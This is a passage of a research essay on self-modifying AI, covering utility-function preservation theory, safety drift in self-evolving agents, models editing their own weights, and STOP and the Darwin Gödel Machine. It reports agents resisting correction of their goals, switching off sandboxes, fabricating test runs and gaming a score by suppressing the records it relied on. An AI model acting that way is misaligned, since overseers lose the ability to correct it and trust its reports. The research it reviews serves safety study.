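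He also allows a few exceptions. An agent might have the odd goal of storing a utility function that always equals zero, which it could achieve only by replacing the one it has. An agent whose utility function took up a lot of memory might delete parts it never expected to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and show this desire to its enemies to deter them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a criminal system might accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment.

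In all these cases the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its present goals. The argument therefore predicts that an agent will make only the goal changes that serve its present goals, and usually there won't be any. This is slightly weaker than predicting that its goals will never change.

### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tests this argument mathematically. In one version of the model, every action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the agent's next utility function. The agent can choose any function. This is more freedom than a real agent would have, but an agent that behaves well with it should also behave well with less.

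They compare three ways of valuing an action:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\right]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

*u_t* is the present utility function and *u_{t+1}* is the one the agent would have next. *V* is the value of everything later, discounted by a factor γ. The superscript on *V* shows which version of itself the agent expects to choose its later actions. π is the agent as it is now, and π_{t+1} is the agent after the change. The subscript *t* on *V* means that the agent also scores later events with its present utility function.

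Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point, the agent wins 60% of its games, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Winning every game forever would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent can normally expect 6. It can type the command while playing the next game. After that, all moves would be equally good by its new utility function, so suppose it plays at random and always loses.

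| Agent | Scores games by | Expects later games to be played by | Value of not typing the command | Value of typing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New function | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present function | Its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present function | Its changed self | 6 | 0.6 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to switch to a utility function that gives a perfect score whatever happens. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep that score, and people might struggle to stop it.

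The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whatever it types, so it has no reason to type or avoid the command and may ruin itself by accident. Designers are likely to build this kind of agent if they assume that its actions can't affect the agent itself, as Hutter's original AIXI model does.

The realistic agent predicts that it would lose every game after the next one, so it doesn't type the command. It can still accept a rewrite that lets it find the same moves faster.

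Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since its valuation is the expected score under the original utility function. They also prove that every later version it chooses will act optimally by that function, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Under that condition, even the ignorant agent would leave the command alone.

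The theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Omohundro discusses a similar problem, in which a robot whose goal is to increase the number in its record of wins could just edit the number. He recommends defining the goal by what should happen in the world, but this is much harder to program than a counter.

### What the right valuation leaves unsolved

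A realistic agent protects its initial utility function even if the function is wrong. If its designers try to correct the function, the agent will resist, because an agent with the corrected function would do worse by the original one. For the same reason, an agent that is supposed to learn what people want by gradually revising its utility function would rather turn off the learning. Everitt and colleagues mention both problems and add that a realistic agent may stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score.

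The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. A real rewrite could contain a copying error, and small risks add up here as they do for the Gödel machine. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the goals without anyone noticing, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 rewrites will do so. Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk per rewrite of about one in 100,000. The total would be much lower if the errors had a common cause, and would stay at 0.1% in the extreme case where either all the rewrites go wrong or none do. The risk could also grow, because a bad rewrite might damage the code that checks the next one. Once an error gets through, a realistic agent will protect the corrupted goals just as it protected the original ones.

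Engineers could store the original utility function where the agent can't change it, and compare the two after every rewrite. This would catch copying errors, but it wouldn't help if the rewrite changed the concepts the goals refer to. The mail sorter, for example, loses 20 points for junking a real message. Suppose a redesign replaces its categories of "junk" and "real" with hundreds of finer ones. The utility function still contains the word "real", but the new version has to decide whether that includes a receipt with an advertisement at the bottom. If it decides that such receipts aren't real messages, it can throw them away without losing any points, and engineers won't detect the change because the utility function still matches the stored copy.

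A more basic problem for trained systems is that their goals aren't written down anywhere. A language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from the combined effect of billions of weights, so there is no separate utility function to copy or compare. Omohundro's suggestion that the system write out its goals would help only if the description were accurate, since a later version built from it would lack any goals it left out. For now, researchers mostly have to test how a system behaves before and after it changes.

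### Drift in agents that learn from experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues ran such tests on language-model agents that update their weights, memory, tools or workflow. These agents update themselves to get better results on their tasks, rather than choosing updates by the realistic valuation. The experiments therefore show what can happen when Omohundro's premises are false, and aren't evidence against his argument.

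In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. In a second experiment, a program optimised the workflow of a coding system over 20 iterations. In a third, researchers gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a short instruction, such as one telling the agent to treat its memories only as references.

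| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The optimised workflow generated three answers and combined them into one, but the combining step favoured detailed answers. When someone asked for malicious software, that step favoured a version that contacted the attacker's server over one that only printed a message. The model's weights had not changed, and no part of the workflow instructed the model to be less careful.

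Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves gradually became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. A customer-service agent with a growing memory changed much more abruptly. It behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had dropped sharply. This part of the study used only ten test questions at a time, so the exact timing is unreliable.

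Some of the other results are weaker evidence about goals. The agents created or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but many of these failures were ordinary security mistakes in programming. The researchers wrote the past cases in the third row of the table by hand, so those results show that bad memories can mislead an agent, but not how often an agent would collect such memories by itself.

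In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that Shao and colleagues compared average safety before and after updates without showing that particular updates caused particular failures. They built 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and other records. In each sequence, one agent could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools while it worked, and a matching agent couldn't. They then blocked further revisions to the first agent and gave both the same safety tests. In one case, an agent that had learned from earlier feedback to give fuller answers later disclosed access details that the recipient didn't need, while the matching agent kept them private.

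The self-revising agents completed more of the test tasks in all but one comparison, so the updates that caused the failures often came with real improvements. Because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the self-revising agent failed and its partner stayed safe, the benchmark can't show how common such failures are, but it is good evidence that they exist and that self-revision contributes to them. Kimi K2.5, one of the three language models tested, also judged all the results.

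In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored memories only of harmless tasks, yet attacks on them soon succeeded more often. None of the models returned to its original level of safety, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. A simulation described in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests that behaviour changes significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though this number is a rough estimate.

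One possible cause is that safety training can slightly weaken a model's reasoning. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a process that selects for performance will therefore tend to discard the effects of that training. The survey also describes a "tipping process" in which small losses build up until the agent's good behaviour collapses. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes detecting drift before this collapse, using thresholds based on measurements from a calibration phase. Such a system would need to compare each version with the original as well as the previous one, or it could miss a long series of small changes in the same direction.

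### Losing the ability to learn

An agent could also keep its goals but damage its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this problem the *utility-learning tension*. A change may improve an agent's score on its current data but make it worse at learning from new data.

In one example, an agent sorts numbers into two classes by fitting a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. With ten data points, a polynomial of degree nine can match any labels, even random ones. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the agent will classify the next number correctly, although every increase in the degree looked like an improvement.

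Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn if and only if there is a limit on the *capacity* of all the rules it could reach by modifying itself. Capacity is the largest number of points that those rules can label in every possible way. They suggest accepting a change only if it reduces errors on separate data by more than a set margin and stays within a capacity limit chosen in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error rate by some minimum amount. If that amount is one percentage point, an agent that starts with a 30% error rate can accept at most 20 changes when the best rule within the limit has a 10% error rate.

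The agent might get a higher score by weakening these tests, so something has to protect them too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. Their guarantee covers even the worst possible data, and they acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well where worst-case theory guarantees nothing. An agent that exceeds the limit might therefore still learn well in practice, but it would no longer have the guarantee.

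*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety, because an agent also has to learn from people's corrections. After enough changes to itself, it might learn only the particular cases people corrected. Unlike the realistic chess player, such an agent could accept every correction and still make the same mistake in the next unfamiliar situation.

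## Language models, and experiments in editing their weights

People wrote a fairly short training program for the most general AI systems of 2026, and that program set the billions of weights that make up the intelligent part. A seed AI was supposed to read its own source code, but a language model's source code contains very little of its ability.

### What people write and what training adds

A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x_N* and a network with weights θ, the usual measure of error is

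$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a text contains "the capital of France is Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. At 50%, it would add 0.7. For each weight, the training program calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The list of these numbers is the *gradient*. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this on more text.

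This phase, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that earn a reward, such as correct maths solutions. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and claims leading results for the model in fields including cybersecurity, science and office work. The basic method is simple enough for coursework. For example, students build a small chatbot from scratch in a case study in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026).

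Programmers still decide a great deal besides the scaffold:

- *The network's design.* The open model that Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* has 64 layers. In 48 of them, the network keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token.
- *The data.* Someone chooses which texts and exercises the model learns from, and in what proportions.
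- *The training objective.* Predicting the next token is one objective, and getting a program to pass its tests is another.

The weights contain far more data than a team could write by hand. That open model has 27 billion weights at 16 bits each, for a total of 54 gigabytes, 72 times the size of the human genome. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, so both the program and its stored data stay fixed while people use the model.

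### The bitter lesson

In a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into a program. He wrote that this is satisfying and helps for a while, but that progress then levels off and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he named search and learning as the two methods that can use more computing power in this way. He wanted researchers to build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

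Cyc fits this pattern well. So, in part, does Yudkowsky's design, which relied on people to work out the subsystems of a mind.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The networks that took over computer vision, for example, work partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. His argument is stronger now, because people also design elaborate scaffolds and training environments, such as collections of programming tasks with automatic tests. Sutton's supporters can answer that these are temporary too, and that a better model often makes part of an old scaffold unnecessary. The disagreement so far is about how long hand design will stay useful, since both sides accept that developers still do a lot of it.

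Language models can do a wide range of tasks, although there is no accepted theory of which parts a mind needs. Their success is awkward for anyone who hoped to build general intelligence from first principles. Perhaps such a theory was never necessary, as it wasn't for evolution, or perhaps language models are not a direct route to general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the networks that Brooks had in mind, thinks language models are a detour because he believes a system can't learn enough about the physical world by predicting words. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes separate modules for perceiving the world, predicting the effects of actions, scoring the results and choosing what to do. The plan resembles the older hand-built architectures, except that most of the modules would be trained.

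Sutton doesn't consider language models a clear example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. In his view, the text they train on is one more store of human knowledge, and systems that learn from experience will overtake language models. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, because the model gets feedback on its own attempts. But the learning stops when the developers freeze the weights.

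This dispute makes only a limited difference to self-modification, because the machines that LeCun and Sutton have in mind would also keep most of their ability in trained weights and would have the same trouble interpreting them.

### Code without comments

An ordinary program has named functions and comments that explain why a line is there, so a programmer who wants to change how a mail sorter treats receipts can search the code for "receipt". A network's weights are a very large collection of unlabeled numbers, and a single number may play a part in many unrelated tasks. A language model that read its own source code would learn how its layers combine numbers, but not why it gets geometry problems wrong.

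Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025) write in *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* that weights have traditionally been viewed as "opaque byproducts of optimization". Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that most researchers therefore work on other things, such as data and network design.

Weights are partly readable, though. *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer* describes a method for changing thousands of a model's stored facts at once, for example so that the model outputs "baseball" as Michael Jordan's sport. In that work, people choose which facts to change and supply the new ones.

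Networks that change weights are also much older than language models. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace them to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, in which one network learned to set the weights of another, and later a network learned to modify itself. They think such systems were hard to scale because they had to search through raw weights or low-level code. A language model can narrow the search by reasoning in ordinary language about possible changes.

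Ren and colleagues also compare changes to the weights with changes to the scaffold, which are usually faster and easier to undo. Weight changes are slower but last across many tasks. A model can change its weights either by arranging for ordinary training to change them or by writing new numbers itself.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

A model doesn't have to understand its weights if a training program calculates the new ones. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, which presents a system called SEAL. It works in four steps:

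1. The model receives something new, such as a passage of text, and writes a *self-edit*. This contains training data and can also contain settings for the training, such as how fast to learn and how many times to repeat the data.
2. An ordinary training program trains the model on this data, which changes its weights.
3. The system tests the updated model on a task, and the result becomes the reward.
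4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of self-edit that earned a high reward.

In MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger compares a self-edit to a study sheet. A good one has the right length and enough variety that studying it improves the model.

Because of step 4, SEAL both trains on its own notes and gets better at writing them, so one round of learning can make later rounds more effective. This is a limited kind of recursive self-improvement, since people still supply the tests and the training program, and the model can adjust only some of the settings. The researchers tested SEAL on absorbing new facts and on learning a task from a few examples, which are also narrow goals compared with general intelligence.

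### GPT-6 Astra edits a small model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT's computer science laboratory published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a small reasoning model that tended to repeat the same text until it ran out of tokens.

Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, to the next layer. If the hidden state had only two numbers, it would be like a point on a map, and a *direction* would be like a compass bearing. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the mathematics is the same. According to Fan and colleagues' summary of the post, Astra traced the loops to a single direction and removed it from two layers. It tested its edits by running the small model and did no training.

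An edit of this kind replaces the matrix *W* that produces a layer's output:

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

Here *u* is the direction, with length 1, and α is the fraction of the layer's output along *u* to remove. If the output is (10, 4), *u* is (1, 0) and α is 0.05, the new output is (9.5, 4), which is 5% smaller along *u* and otherwise unchanged.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the paper's automated newsroom, reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and that the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. It also reports that Astra couldn't improve another small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

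Probably the small model could already solve these problems and the loops kept it from giving its answers, since an edit to so few weights is unlikely to have taught it much mathematics. That would also explain the failure with Gemma. The experiment isn't a case of self-improvement, because Astra edited a far less capable model.

### A model edits its own weights

Two weeks later, on 16 November, Fan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Illinois, posted a preprint in which the model being edited also does the editing. They used Qwen3.5, a family of open models, in sizes of 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights.

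At the start of a session, the model received its own graded answers to 256 maths problems. It could then use Python to read its weights and write new ones. It could also run itself up to 20 times, either to look at its hidden states or to answer the same problems with and without an edit. The software blocked gradients and every other form of training.

In its first session, the 27-billion-weight model could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Nearly all the answers it finished were right, but 35% of its answers ran out of tokens. The model examined one of these unfinished answers, which ended by repeating the same four sentences, and found that the hidden state returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens. It weakened the corresponding direction in ten matrices. This helped on ten looping problems it had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, so it withdrew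 the edit.

Tests at that length were slow, so the researchers set the limit at 4,096 tokens for a second session. The model first edited late layers, where its finished and unfinished answers differed most, but most of these edits made it worse. It then tried layer 8, where it averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones and removed 5% of the direction between the two averages. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which is barely statistically significant.

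The researchers had given the model its method. They told it to start with its wrong and unfinished answers, find the components responsible, and test changes at several strengths. They also supplied a ready-made function for removing a direction. The model chose the layer, the direction and the strength.

#### Eight sessions with an outside check

The researchers then added a check. When the model had settled on an edit, the software tested it on 256 problems that the model couldn't see or use during the session. The model looked at the result and either submitted the edit or withdrew it. These are the first eight sessions, with changes in percentage points:

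| Session | Edit | Decision | Change in the check | Change on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster fading in 7 layers | Submitted | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction subtracted five times over in layer 63 | Submitted | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | Withdrew | – | – |
| 5 | Faster fading in layer 62 | Withdrew | +0.2 | – |
| 6 | Slower fading in 9 layers | Withdrew | +0.2 | – |
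| 8 | Slightly faster fading in 48 layers | Submitted | +2.5 | +6.6 |

"Fading" refers to layers that keep a running summary of the text, in which older material gradually loses influence. The gain in session 1 could easily be chance, but the gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be chance. Two sessions under an earlier version of the check ended without a submitted edit.

Fan and colleagues write that over eight consecutive sessions the model's "accuracy only rises", from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and finally 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one rather than adding to it, although the description sounds as if the edits accumulated.

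The sessions differed only in the random seed for the model's replies, so their order is arbitrary. Three such results will be in rising order by chance one time in six. The check didn't ensure a rise either, because it compared each edit with the original model, not with the edit it would replace. Session 2's edit did better on that check than session 8's.

The experiment therefore didn't test recursive self-improvement, which would require the edited model to run the next session and find better edits than the original could. The researchers suggest this as future work. Their paper opens with a line from Turing's 1947 lecture about machines that alter their own instructions, but leaves out the caveat that follows it.

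#### What the best edit did

Session 8's edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a slightly larger change than the rise in accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain therefore probably came from answers that the model now finished within the token limit.

Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were loops, by the researchers' definition. Many of the other unfinished answers may just have been long, and some of those might have been correct with a higher token limit and no edit. The edit still has a practical advantage, because a higher limit increases the computation used for long answers and the edit doesn't.

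It also shows how coarse this way of editing is. The gradient gives a separate number for each of the 27 billion weights. Without the gradient, the model has to find changes simple enough to describe in a few lines of code. It would be useful to compare the model with a simple program that tries a range of values for the same few settings. If that program did as well, the model's reasoning would have contributed little beyond choosing the settings.

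#### Smaller models

The three smaller models each had one complete session on their own weights, and none of them improved.

- *2 billion weights.* About 90% of its code failed to run. It told itself it was "a text model without actual neural network weights", and made no edit.
- *4 billion weights.* It added random noise and made other guesses. In each of 17 tests the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end.
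- *9 billion weights.* It also added noise, and tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, where no loss could show up. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The larger model clearly ran better experiments. But it too withdrew its edit at the token limit all four sizes shared, so no size improved itself under equal conditions. Testing one family of models in so few sessions can't establish where the ability begins. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure is good evidence that a system shouldn't choose all the tests for its own changes.

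#### Repairing a damaged copy

In another experiment, the researchers copied the 27-billion-weight model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong random noise. The copy could no longer solve anything. They told the undamaged model that some values in the copy were corrupt, but not which ones. It compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical weight. The largest was 1,397 times the typical size in one matrix, and no more than about 162 times in any other. The model limited the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others.

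The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model had correctly identified the damaged matrix, but its other changes lowered accuracy. When the researchers applied only the change to that matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The repair also worked on tasks with images, which no session had included. On six sets of these tasks, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original.

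This result is better evidence of skill at finding faults than the small gains in maths, because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong. But the fault was unusually easy to see. Noise less than a third as strong had hardly affected the model, so the researchers used noise strong enough to stand out in a simple comparison of sizes. The undamaged model also did all the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that a damaged model could repair itself.

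#### Side effects

Fan and colleagues want every self-edited model tested for safety as well as performance, then confirmed by a person, before anyone uses it. The Rio Times points out that their paper measures only accuracy and whether the model finishes its answers. The newspaper had found no independent replication by 26 November.

Maths scores are a poor guide to whether an edit to a model's weights has made it less safe. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction from a chat model's weights can stop it refusing harmful requests. The 27-billion-weight model used the same operation to make itself finish its answers. If a direction it removed also affected refusals, neither its own tests nor the outside check would have detected the change.

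## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that rewrite their own code

A scaffold is much easier to edit than weights, and by 2023 language models could write code fairly well. An agent could therefore rewrite its own scaffold without changing the model. Unlike Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, it couldn't prove that a rewrite was useful, because the effect of a change depends on how the language model responds to it. A new tool might help one model but make another perform worse. So researchers had their agents test each change and measure the result.

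### STOP: an improver applied to itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is also a program, it can work on its own code.

To do that, it needs a score for improvers. STOP uses the average score that other programs reach after the improver has worked on them:

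$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

*I* is the improver, *L* is the language model, and *D* is a set of tasks, each with a starting program *s* and a scoring function *u*. If an improver produces two programs that score 70% and 30%, its own score is their average, 50%. In each round, the current improver tries to write a new improver with a higher score.

The main task used strings of ten bits. Each string is labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd, but some of the labels are wrong. A program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. Average accuracy rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more.

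One of the improvers GPT-4 revised also beat the original on five other problems without further changes. On a standard type of logic puzzle, its programs scored 75.1% and the original's scored 21.2%. The scores were much closer, 22.1% and 20.6%, on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4 never saw the bit-string task while revising the improver, so it had to find general techniques, such as keeping the best few attempts and building on each.

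A program could easily get a misleadingly high score. One returned its answers in an unexpected format and got an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. When the researchers didn't enforce limits on how often a program could call the model, programs that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the improver kept them. In a separate check of 10,000 proposed rewrites, GPT-4 switched off a sandbox, which restricts what code can do, in 0.42% of cases. An explicit warning did not significantly change that rate.

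STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can damage all the later ones.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) avoids this by keeping an archive of old versions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a population of coding agents that edit their own code. The paper gives the agents' scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python software projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in six programming languages.

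The archive starts with one deliberately simple agent. It has a tool for running commands and another for viewing, creating or overwriting whole files. In the SWE-bench run, the language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each cycle has five steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. *Diagnose a failure.* A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request that a programmer might receive.
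3. *Edit.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. *Test.* The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. *Archive.* Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

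$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to have the next child.

The DGM's rule for accepting a new version is therefore very lenient, and the benchmark score mainly affects how often an agent reproduces. This helps when two edits are useful only together. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents. A system that rejected every drop in score would have discarded those two and never produced their descendants.

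An agent can't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The diagnosis step is also fixed.

### Did self-editing help?

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

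Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row tests the effect of recursion by having the first agent make every edit, so the agents still improve but their editor doesn't. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so ordinary search with a fixed editor may account for most of the improvement. Self-editing added the other 11 points. It also seems to have made the agents better at editing, since 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 33% in the fixed-editor version.

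Removing the archive hurt performance much more than removing self-editing. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps in the table are probably too large to be chance if the other versions vary as little. However, a SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while a run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000. With the same budget, the version without self-editing could have run longer, although its gains had already slowed.

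### Were the gains fitted to the benchmark?

When a system tests dozens of agents on the same tasks and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. Suppose 40 equally good agents each have a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The best score will probably be above 50%.

The Polyglot results show how much this can matter. On the full set of tasks, the first agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as on the sample, but the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 38.0% on the sample. About a third of the apparent gain disappeared, but the remaining gain of 16.5 points is still large.

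Another concern is that the model that diagnoses failures sees the benchmark's private tests. It could pass on answers to particular tasks, and the agent could store them in its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. They also moved the evolved agents to other models and to the other benchmark:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Language model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
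|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 30.7% on that benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench came close to that score on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, so stored answers couldn't explain its result.

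The last two rows don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements carry over between models in general. Polyglot has 225 tasks, so the gains in those rows are about three tasks each. The agent in those rows had evolved with o3-mini as its language model, and most of its changes apparently helped only that model.

### Falsified tests

When the record of earlier steps was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote what looked like a test run with passing results, without having run anything. Later steps could then rely on those made-up results.

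Zhang and colleagues tried to use the DGM to fix the problem. They put markers in the records of real tool use and gave agents a higher score for using tools without inventing results. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 after making changes that included detecting and removing invented results. Another got a perfect score without solving the problem, because it had stopped producing the records that the check relied on, although its instructions said not to change them.

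The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents, because agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. They counted the perfect score as a failure and published the change that had produced it. All the agents ran in a sandbox with time limits, and the archive recorded every edit.

The agent changed the evidence that the scoring code used, not the scoring code itself, so protecting part of the code from changes, as Lenat did in EURISKO, wouldn't have been enough. To prevent this, software that the agent can't edit has to record what the agent does.

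### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that is good at solving tasks may still be bad at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), by Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues, therefore evaluates a possible parent by its *clade*, which is the agent together with all its descendants. The name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade.

Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children solved 10 of 60 each. Agent B solved only 24, but its two children solved 30 each. The DGM would be more likely to pick A as the next parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds each agent's results to its children's, which gives 50 out of 180 for A and 84 out of 180 for B, so it favours B.

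Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the selection rule in full. For each family with *s* successes and *f* failures, the system draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+s),\ \kappa(1+f)\big)$$

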